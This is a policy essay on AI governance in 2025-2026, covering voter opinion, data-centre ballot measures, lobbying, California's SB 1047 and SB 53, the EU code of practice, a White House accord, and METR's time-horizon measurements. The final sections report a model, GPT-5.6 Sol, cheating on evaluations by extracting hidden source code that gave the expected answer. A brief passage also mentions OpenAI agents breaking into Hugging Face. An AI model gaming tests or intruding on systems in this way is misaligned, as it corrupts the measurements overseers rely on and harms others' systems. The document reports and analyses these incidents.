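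Voters who say human extinction is likely but care more about the price of food are not necessarily irrational. They may doubt that Congress could prevent extinction, or may have said "likely" without thinking much about it, whereas they have to pay for groceries every week.

### What the newcomers want

The most visible newcomers are opponents of data centres, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that Ohio residents objected to rising electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and secrecy about the projects. Conserve Ohio, a coalition of lawyers and other residents, helped more than a dozen communities draft restrictions and wants to amend the state constitution to prohibit large data centres.

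This campaign and the AI safety community could both slow the training of new models, since training needs a lot of computing power. But they have different goals. Suppose a company drops a planned data centre in Ohio and builds it in Malaysia. That would satisfy the Ohio residents but not a safety researcher, because the company would still train the same model, under another government's rules. Or suppose the company stays, pays for its own power station and plants trees around the site. Many neighbours might then accept the data centre, though the model would be no safer.

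Labour unions have joined the debate out of concern for jobs. Sun told Qureshi that when factories automated in the twentieth century, unions could bargain with employers over the new machines, for example by tying higher wages to higher productivity. Most office workers today have no union to bargain for them. Unions and safety researchers can both support a slower introduction of AI, but solving the problem of control would not protect jobs, because an AI that does exactly what its owner asks is also a better replacement for a clerk.

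Parents and social conservatives often worry about what chatbots do to children and to relationships. Sun describes social conservatives' alarm at AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Navigator found that 46% of mothers were more anxious than hopeful about AI and 21% were more hopeful. Among fathers, 29% were more anxious and 37% more hopeful. Religious belief also seems to matter somewhat. In the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 32% of evangelical Christians strongly agreed that AI posed risks to humanity, compared with 24% of other Americans. These groups could support the safety community's demand for independent tests before release, but they would want to test for different things, such as a chatbot flattering a lonely teenager for six hours a day, which may be just what its maker intended.

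Politicians have joined from both ends of the spectrum. The Blaze reports that in September Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Steve Bannon, who signed the 2025 open letter against superintelligence, has also called for federal action. This is close to what many in the safety community want. But according to Cato, Sanders has also called for a national ban on data centres, which would restrict ordinary uses of AI along with the most dangerous ones. Others see AI mainly as a question of wealth. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in Congress, promised to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires".

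Trump took the other side, calling warnings about AI a "hoax", and his voters may have followed him. In 2023, 70% of Trump's voters were worried about the risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. In Politico's 2026 poll, which used a different question, the order was reversed, and about 72% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 61% of Trump's. But 17% of both groups thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, so the parties are still much closer on this than on most issues. In the ABC poll, 26% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 19% the Republicans, and 49% neither.

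The safety community has not agreed on how far to join this coalition. Sun says its members are split over whether the broader backlash distracts from the biggest risks, and she sees a real danger that they will waste effort. But she also thinks a broad political movement could coexist with precise policymaking. A senator who needs votes from people angry about electricity prices might still be willing to add a clause on testing frontier models.

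### AI on the ballot

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters approved 44 local measures restricting data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Only Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, voted in favour of data centres. Many of the margins were wide. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% voted to prohibit data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that voters in Piqua also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, after the commissioners approved a project for Meta.

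These places were not typical, because measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. In a poll by Ohio Northern University, 55% of adults across the state opposed data centres in their communities, a much smaller majority than in Trenton.

It is harder to say how much AI helped the Democrats win both chambers of Congress. Miller and colleagues describe several winners who had campaigned against data centres, including Sherrod Brown, who took an Ohio Senate seat from the Republican Jon Husted, and Gina Hinojosa, who defeated the governor of Texas. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin cite an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor.

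But voters in exit polls can call any number of issues crucial. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the roughly 100,000 people surveyed in the AP Voter Poll called AI crucial. About nine in ten said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor. Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that more than half called government corruption crucial.

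Ohio offers a rough check on whether fights over data centres made AI unusually important to voters there. Cato reports that 55% of Ohio voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, almost the same as the national 56%. Perhaps the national campaign had raised the issue everywhere, or perhaps people say yes to most issues a pollster reads out.

Brown beat Husted by 50% to 45.1%, so the race would have been tied if about one voter in 40 had switched from Brown to Husted. Brown ran advertisements calling Husted "the face of data centers", and either those or inflation could easily have swayed that many voters.

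Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, makes the best statistical case that the issue affected the vote. Their August survey of 1,000 adults found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. This doesn't show that data centres changed anyone's vote. Someone who had turned against Trump because of prices may also have turned against the data centres he was promoting. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own area but still voted mainly for Republicans. AI probably helped the Democrats in some close races, but it was a secondary issue in an election about prices and Trump.

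### The money

Two rival political networks spent heavily on AI policy during the midterm campaign. Public First, which supports stricter regulation, says it spent more than $63 million, while Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. One of their main disputes is whether a national law should override state AI laws.

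Both networks depend on money from the AI industry. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, part of the rival network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic may sincerely support regulation, but the contest was still largely between people who build AI and people who invest in it.

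Leading the Future had a higher success rate than Public First, partly because many of its candidates had safe seats and would have won anyway. It backed 48 candidates for Congress and 41 had won by the time of the report, with two races undecided, whereas Public First backed 17 and ten won. Some of Leading the Future's winners did not share its aims. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

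The fight over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, is more informative because the two networks were on opposite sides. Bores lost a Democratic primary in June even though Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million against him. The victory also cost Leading the Future a planned $25 million donation, which Brockman dropped after many OpenAI employees objected.

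After the primaries, both networks mostly avoided close contests. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, published five days before the election, which found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In one late exception, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News). Graham lost even though Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. Her defeat may have had more to do with the Republicans' bad year than with AI, but it will not encourage other candidates to seek such help.

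### One debate or two?

This evidence can be read as showing that the debate about AI risk has become a public one. Most Americans say they followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, and salience nearly doubled between August and October, when warnings about AI agents and extinction were widely reported. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, mentioned human extinction in his victory speech. When Navigator asked people to choose their top two concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, making it the most common choice. But that category combined threats to humanity with weapons, cyberattacks and scams, so the result doesn't show how many people were thinking of the safety community's main worry.

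On the other reading, the public has joined a different debate, about jobs, electricity bills and corporate power. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of adults said AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share said the companies were trying to give themselves more power. Broadband Breakfast's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reports that electricity prices were already a major issue in state elections a year before the midterms. When the survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo asked Americans to explain their opposition to data centres, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Angela Huffman, who organised against a data centre in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told reporters that she did not oppose AI.

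The second reading explains the votes better. Brendan Steinhauser runs a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI, so he had a strong incentive to attribute the votes to concern about AI safety. He instead attributed them to fears about jobs, livelihoods and energy prices, and to anger at "Big Tech oligarchs".

But the ballot measures cannot show everything that people care about. Sun thinks most people see data-centre protests as their only way to influence AI. A Trenton resident who feared superintelligence could vote on a data centre but not on superintelligence. Exit polls show that people who expect AI to harm society are more likely to oppose a data centre nearby. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as two distinct forms of hostility to AI, which seems right, though many people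 share both.

The AI ethics community has argued about concentrated power and harm to workers for years, so the public's debate isn't really new either. Most of what voters complained about in November is closer to that community's concerns than to the safety community's. Both communities can now point to majorities that agree with them, but people organised, campaigned and voted over jobs, bills and the power of technology companies, while fear of extinction, though common, has so far influenced few votes.

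## Who is heard when the rules are written?

Rules about frontier models have come mostly from small groups of legislators, officials, appointed experts and company executives. Anyone else who wants to affect the rules has to reach these people, which is much easier for some than for others.

### Ways to reach the people who write rules

An organisation can give a legislator a draft, testify at a hearing, answer a public consultation or hire lobbyists. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 648 companies that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. The rise suggests more companies think the rules are worth influencing. The count doesn't show which companies succeed, and it includes a company with one lobbyist on the same basis as a company with fifty.

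A donor can also pay for a specialist to work inside government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Offices with no technical staff may welcome the help. But a fellow who drafts a senator's questions can influence a hearing without being named in its record.

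Some influence comes after a law has passed. The EU's AI Act relies on technical standards for much of its detail, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes the bodies that write them as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it was looking for industry influence. Still, the standards also cover how to prevent violations of fundamental rights, on which engineers have no special authority.

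Public argument sometimes reaches officials directly. In a critical review of research on existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that the president of the European Commission repeated the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, less than four months after its publication. Officials can also challenge such warnings. According to Wang, Vice President Kamala Harris asked at the Bletchley summit that November whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfakes.

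### California's bill on catastrophic risk

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have been the first American law aimed mainly at catastrophes caused by frontier models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzes the bill as it stood that April. Under that version, a developer would have had to decide before training a very large model whether it could reasonably rule out certain hazards. These included help with a weapon that causes mass casualties, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage, and equally costly crimes that the model commits on its own. A developer that could not rule them out would have needed safeguards, including a way to shut the model down completely, and could not have trained or released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

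A new state office would have reviewed the developers' certificates, and the attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $200 million, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million. Developers would also have had to follow guidance that included the industry's own best practices, so the companies would have helped set the standard the state judged them by.

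Bareis and colleagues write that CAIS "co-drafted" the bill. The committee's analysis instead lists CAIS's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, as one of three co-sponsors, along with Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that backs a bill and often helps write it, so "co-drafted" may well be accurate, but the official record does not show who wrote what. Bareis and colleagues also date the governor's veto to August, a month too early, which is another reason to prefer the legislature's description.

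The co-sponsors wanted the bill for different reasons. Teri Olle, who directed Economic Security California Action, said in a statement published by Scott Wiener's office that she wanted to hold large technology companies accountable for their "outsized influence and unchecked power". Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund told KQED that people did not have to find stories of killer AI plausible to support the bill, because hackers and foreign states could use ordinary generative AI to attack infrastructure. The bill also provided for a public computing cluster, which Wiener's office said would let small companies, researchers and community groups take part in developing large AI systems. The bill therefore addressed some concerns about concentrated power, but it would not have helped people whom hiring software had unfairly rejected.

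In April the committee reported support from technology companies and labour organisations, and opposition from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, and a coalition of other industry associations. The opposition had grown by July, when Fortune (2024) named the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator among the critics. Chamber of Progress's *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists the state's Chamber of Commerce and an association of advertisers among the bill's opponents, but also individual researchers, including Jeremy Howard, who co-founded two small AI organisations. One argument against the bill deserved an answer regardless of who was paying for the campaign. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models, which safety researchers themselves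 use to study how AI works.

OpenAI opposed the bill too. According to a summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki, Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any particular provision and had argued only that Congress should act instead. Wiener doubted that Congress would pass anything substantial soon. By late August, his latest amendments had addressed many of the industry's concerns, Fortune reported.

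Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway on 29 September 2024, the date on the co-sponsors' joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). We can't tell from the public record how much his objection about smaller models, the companies' lobbying and his own political plans each contributed. Taken at face value, his objection is a reason for a wider law, which most of the opponents would have liked even less, so the veto alone doesn't show that lobbying caused it.

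In July 2025 Wiener tried again, expanding another bill, SB 53, using recommendations from a panel of experts that Newsom had asked for advice. Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action were again co-sponsors, and the Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS fund. Newsom signed SB 53 that September. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to certify a model before training it. New York followed with Alex Bores' RAISE Act, which also relies mainly on safety plans and incident reports.

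California's second law therefore drew on more expert advice and demanded less of companies. Supporters of SB 1047 eventually got part of what that bill had proposed, though they could still call the result a defeat. The process was also fairly open, with named sponsors, public hearings and an elected governor whom voters could blame for the result.

### The European code of practice

After passing its AI Act, the EU began to write a voluntary code of practice that tells developers of general-purpose models how they can comply with the Act. The Act is vague about what developers must do to control serious risks, so whoever wrote the code would decide much of what the law meant in practice.

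The European Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the EU AI Code of Practice, starting in September 2024. They led four working groups, one chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and took comments from nearly 1,000 participants in industry, civil society and universities (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*). Few rules on AI have involved so many people. But if 1,000 people share a two-hour meeting equally, each gets about seven seconds to speak, and even in four equal groups each gets less than half a minute. Access to the drafters outside the meetings matters more than a place in them.

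Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, used interviews and lobbying documents to investigate industry influence on the EU AI Code. They found that technology companies had more access to the drafters and had "weakened the rules around advanced AI" (Euronews, 2025). Civil society groups could often respond only by adding emojis on an online platform, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The American government also wrote to the Commission to object.

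Both campaign groups exist to expose corporate influence, so it helps that others complained too. *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), from the European Writers' Council, which took part in the process, calls the procedure flawed and too favourable to the AI industry. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in June 2025 that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. That month, Euronews reported, the campaigners also prepared a complaint to the EU's ombudsman about conflicts of interest among the consultancies the Commission had hired to help, though a complaint does not prove that those conflicts existed.

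Some members of the European Parliament had a different objection, about who had the right to decide. In March 2025 they told the Commission that the early drafts were narrowing a law elected legislators had already agreed, which they called a "dangerous, undemocratic move", according to ANSA (2025). If they were right, consulting the thousand participants could not have solved this problem, however fairly the Commission treated them. Consultation can improve how officials carry out a law, but it doesn't give them the authority to change what the law requires.

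The drafters had good reason to talk to the companies, because only a few firms build the models in question and they know which tests are practical. Google can usefully tell a drafter how long a test takes, but its opinion on whether it should have to run the test deserves no more weight than a trade union's or a patients' group's.

The companies also had a kind of leverage that nobody else had, because the code was voluntary and each of them could refuse to sign. A code without major signatories would have embarrassed the Commission. The writers' council could refuse to endorse the text, but that would have done the Commission much less harm. The Commission and the member states' AI board approved the finished code in August 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports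 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, which suggests that the companies did not get everything they wanted, though it doesn't prove that the rules are strict.

### The White House accord

*Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes a US executive order in May 2026 that would have subjected AI models to a longer government review. Officials had spent months negotiating it and had consulted industry executives, but David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, persuaded the president in a last-minute call to drop it. Trump later signed a weaker version at the urging of his chief of staff and treasury secretary, who feared that AI-led cyberattacks would damage the banks.

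A second plan met the same kind of resistance. Demis Hassabis of Google had been proposing an industry-funded body to set standards for AI companies, much as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does for American brokers. Many executives liked the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk did not, and each told Trump so. They worried about who would sit on the body, and that it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not create the body, and accounts differ on how hard Zuckerberg pushed. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reports that Trump called him in the week of 17 August, and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to abandon the plan but wanted its appointees to share the president's light-touch approach.

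About six weeks after that call, Trump and six companies signed an agreement that Zuckerberg had drafted. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and discussed AI regulation with him, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang and sent a draft to other executives. Politico confirmed the story with five people familiar with the meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’*, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. The sources are anonymous and Meta declined to comment, but two news organisations gave much the same account.

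The result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. In the one-page accord, each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unauthorised hacking, to have an internal team and an outside auditor each check that the monitoring works, and to make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

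The promises are sensible, but no court can enforce them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The accord also had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the signatories again. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They agreed only to "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date.

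Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In the autumn's polls, most Americans wanted more regulation than that. Zuckerberg himself called the accord "a start", and its text allows for turning the promises into law later.

The government planned to hear from a wider range of people only after the companies had signed. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of officials, which is to work with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, and to report within 120 days (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February, the day after the companies' last deadline. At its first meeting, the force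 asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models (RedState, *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026). Those are mostly the safety community's subjects, so the force would have to take up parents' worries about chatbots and workers' worries about their jobs some other way.

### Do companies use fear to get the rules they want?

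Vice President JD Vance found it odd that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and compared their request to a Trojan horse. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned companies not to use safety concerns to lobby for a "moat" that keeps out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Both men were describing regulatory capture, in which the rules for an industry end up serving the companies they are supposed to control.

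A strict rule can help a large company by driving out smaller rivals. Suppose a law makes every developer spend $20 million a year on testing. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million, and the start-up may give up. Legislators can reduce this effect by exempting small developers, as Wiener said his bill did. Even if a company gains from a rule, the public may still need it. When safety inspectors ground a careless airline, for example, both its competitors and passengers benefit.

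Internal documents showing that a company backed a rule because it would harm rivals would be strong evidence for the charge. A pattern of companies warning of catastrophe whenever a proposal would hurt their competitors, but staying silent when it would hurt themselves, would be weaker evidence. OpenAI's record partly fits this pattern, since its chief executive signed the extinction statement in 2023 and the company opposed a bill on catastrophic risk the next year. But the record doesn't fit well with the idea that OpenAI was using fear to win strict rules, because the company opposed the strict rules that Wiener proposed.

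Hassabis's proposal comes closest to what the critics have in mind, because leading companies wanted a body that they would fund themselves. However, the people who warned that it would favour OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not neutral, since Meta and Musk's xAI compete with all three. The companies also had an obvious reason to ask for regulation that summer, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Since Trump never created the body, nobody can check whom it would have favoured.

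There is much better evidence that companies use their access to weaken rules. Industry groups fought SB 1047, and companies pressed the drafters in Brussels to relax the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) described a similar push to limit the AI Act's rules on the models behind products like ChatGPT. Bareis and colleagues claim that the investor Marc Andreessen and his ties to Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. Nearly the opposite seems to have happened, since Andreessen's firm opposed SB 1047 and Vance was suspicious of companies that asked for regulation.

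Personal financial interests may matter too. Some White House officials privately looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation. Government ethics rules had required his firm to sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings. The Wall Street Journal does not report that they found any wrongdoing, and Sacks may sincerely believe, as he has said in public, that existing liability law is enough. The accord is a clearer case of capture because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The head of a regulated company helped stall a plan for a regulator, then drafted the promises by which the government would judge his company.

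### Do a few donors have too much influence?

The safety community faces a similar accusation. Someone listed the groups behind SB 1047 with links to effective altruism, including some funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, replied, "EA just doing EA things." Fortune also reported that Open Philanthropy funded CAIS. So there is a documented chain from a large donor, through a non-profit and its lobbying arm, to a bill that reached the governor. The fellowships in Washington also link the same donor to government.

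Bengio's role in Brussels is weaker evidence for this charge. Bareis and colleagues cite it as a sign that people who worry about existential risk have influence, and it probably is. But he is among the most respected computer scientists, so the Commission had good reasons to choose him that were unrelated to donors.

Supporters of the safety groups can reply that most advocacy depends on funders, and that companies have far more to spend on lobbying than charities. They can also point to the labour organisations and critics of corporate power who supported SB 1047, and to polls showing that most Americans want AI regulated. The groups also often lose, as when Newsom vetoed their bill and executives wrote the White House accord.

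These replies show that the donors do not control policy, but they don't fully answer the charge, because donors can influence what legislators consider without controlling what they pass. Most voters who want regulation have never read a bill about it. A funder that can pay lawyers and researchers for two years can turn one of the public's worries into a fully drafted bill, while the others appear only in polls. Frazier saw signs of this influence in May 2024, when a bipartisan group of senators published a plan for AI policy that focused on innovation but included a section on guarding against AI's risks.

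To find out how much the fellowships matter, researchers could compare congressional offices that got a fellow with offices that asked for one and didn't get one. They could count the bills on catastrophic risk that each group introduced, both during the fellowships and in the years before. Offices that already want such a bill may be more likely to ask for a fellow, so a comparison with all other offices could overstate the effect of the fellowships. For SB 1047, the useful evidence would be the early drafts, with a record of who suggested each clause and what the legislators changed.

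On present evidence, a few donors have strongly influenced which proposals reached legislators but have had much less influence on the final rules. That is still a problem for input legitimacy, even if the proposals were good. A legislature could reduce the problem by paying for its own technical staff, who could also help a union or a parents' group turn a complaint into a bill.

### Countries without a voice

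California, Brussels and Washington have all made rules for companies whose products people use around the world. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven international initiatives on AI, including the Bletchley summit's declaration and the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Seven states were party to all of the initiatives, while 118 states, about 61% of the UN's 193 members, were party to none. Those 118 were mainly in the global South.

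The count leaves out agreements within the UN, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, so the 118 countries were not excluded from every discussion. Counting signatures can also overstate influence, because a country that signs a declaration written by others counts the same as the country that wrote the first draft. Probably fewer than the remaining 75 countries had a real say.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, no more than two from the same country, who serve as individuals rather than for their governments. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 despite American opposition. The dialogue is open to every member state, and its first meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel may describe the evidence on risks and opportunities in its reports but may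 not tell governments what to do, and the dialogue cannot make binding rules.

The new bodies give excluded countries better information and a place to speak, which could matter a good deal to a government without its own AI institute, but they don't give these countries bargaining power. If officials in Malawi find that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests in English but answers them in Chichewa, they can now raise this at the UN, and a scientist on the panel might investigate. But the companies' auditors are accountable to boards in the United States, and nothing in the accord makes them test in Chichewa. When the American government disliked the European code, it could write to Brussels, and the Commission had to consider what Washington might do next. Malawi can write the same letter, but it buys too little AI for a company to fear losing its business.

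## Do the rules rest on what AI systems can actually do?

A fair process can still produce a rule on frontier AI that is based on a wrong idea of what the models can do. Officials seldom test a model themselves. A company or an outside group tests it and publishes some of the results, officials interpret those results, and legislators pick a trigger, the fact about a model or company that makes a legal duty apply. A mistake at any of these steps can end up in the rule.

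### What a time horizon measures

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on a measure called the time horizon. METR, a non-profit testing group in Berkeley, California, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task based on how long the task takes professionals. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

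The curve depends on the horizon, h, and on k, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a task takes a person t hours, the agent's chance of completing it is 1/(1 + (t/h)^k). For example, if the horizon is four hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a four-hour task and 20% for a sixteen-hour task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a four-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and that agents usually finish the ones they can do several times faster than a person would. The name misleads people into thinking that an agent with this horizon can work alone for four hours. The test tasks are tidy and self-contained so that a computer can mark them, whereas most programmers have to deal with colleagues, old code and vague instructions.

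In a January post published by METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors warned that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The author also thought people trusted the exact numbers too much. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to over twenty.

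The long-run trend is more reliable than any single estimate. The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months.

### One model, three results

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or breaking the rules of the task as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

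Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, as it usually does. It was 71 hours when METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when METR counted them as successes. The 71-hour estimate was especially uncertain, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (less than two working days to more than five working years). METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

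A model's score can depend heavily on how testers treat cheating. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a test has ten long tasks, and a model solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. It scores 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 60% if the testers exclude the five tasks on which it cheated. Scoring matters so much because a strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, so testers estimate its horizon mostly from a small number of long ones.

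If a law had required a licence for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, Sol would have been well under the limit on METR's usual scoring and well over it on the other two. The right scoring depends on its purpose. A company hiring out Sol as a programmer should count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about cyberattacks has more reason to care about the cheating, since finding a hole in a test takes some of the same skills as finding one in a bank's website. But the 270-hour figure would not measure those skills either, because a model might find the hole in ten minutes however long the honest solution would have taken.

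METR still had to reach a judgement, and it concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. The conclusion may well have been right, but METR based it on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside testers relied partly on the developer's numbers.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in the full title of their November 2026 paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that one of the new tasks asked models to design tests of AI, and that METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that a horizon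 based on software tasks is weak evidence of how well models do work that depends on judgement.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further and argues that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. The evidence comes from OpenAI, where the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predicted. This is a useful check because the work was real. But only OpenAI could collect the data, so a regulator would have to trust the company's account.

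### What outside testers can see

Outside testers see more than the public does, on terms the companies agree to. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under the same terms.

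METR got much deeper access to Anthropic. For about eleven weeks ending in late October 2026, its researchers studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said AI made them about twelve times as productive. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless staff overestimated their productivity or much of the extra work did little to improve the models.

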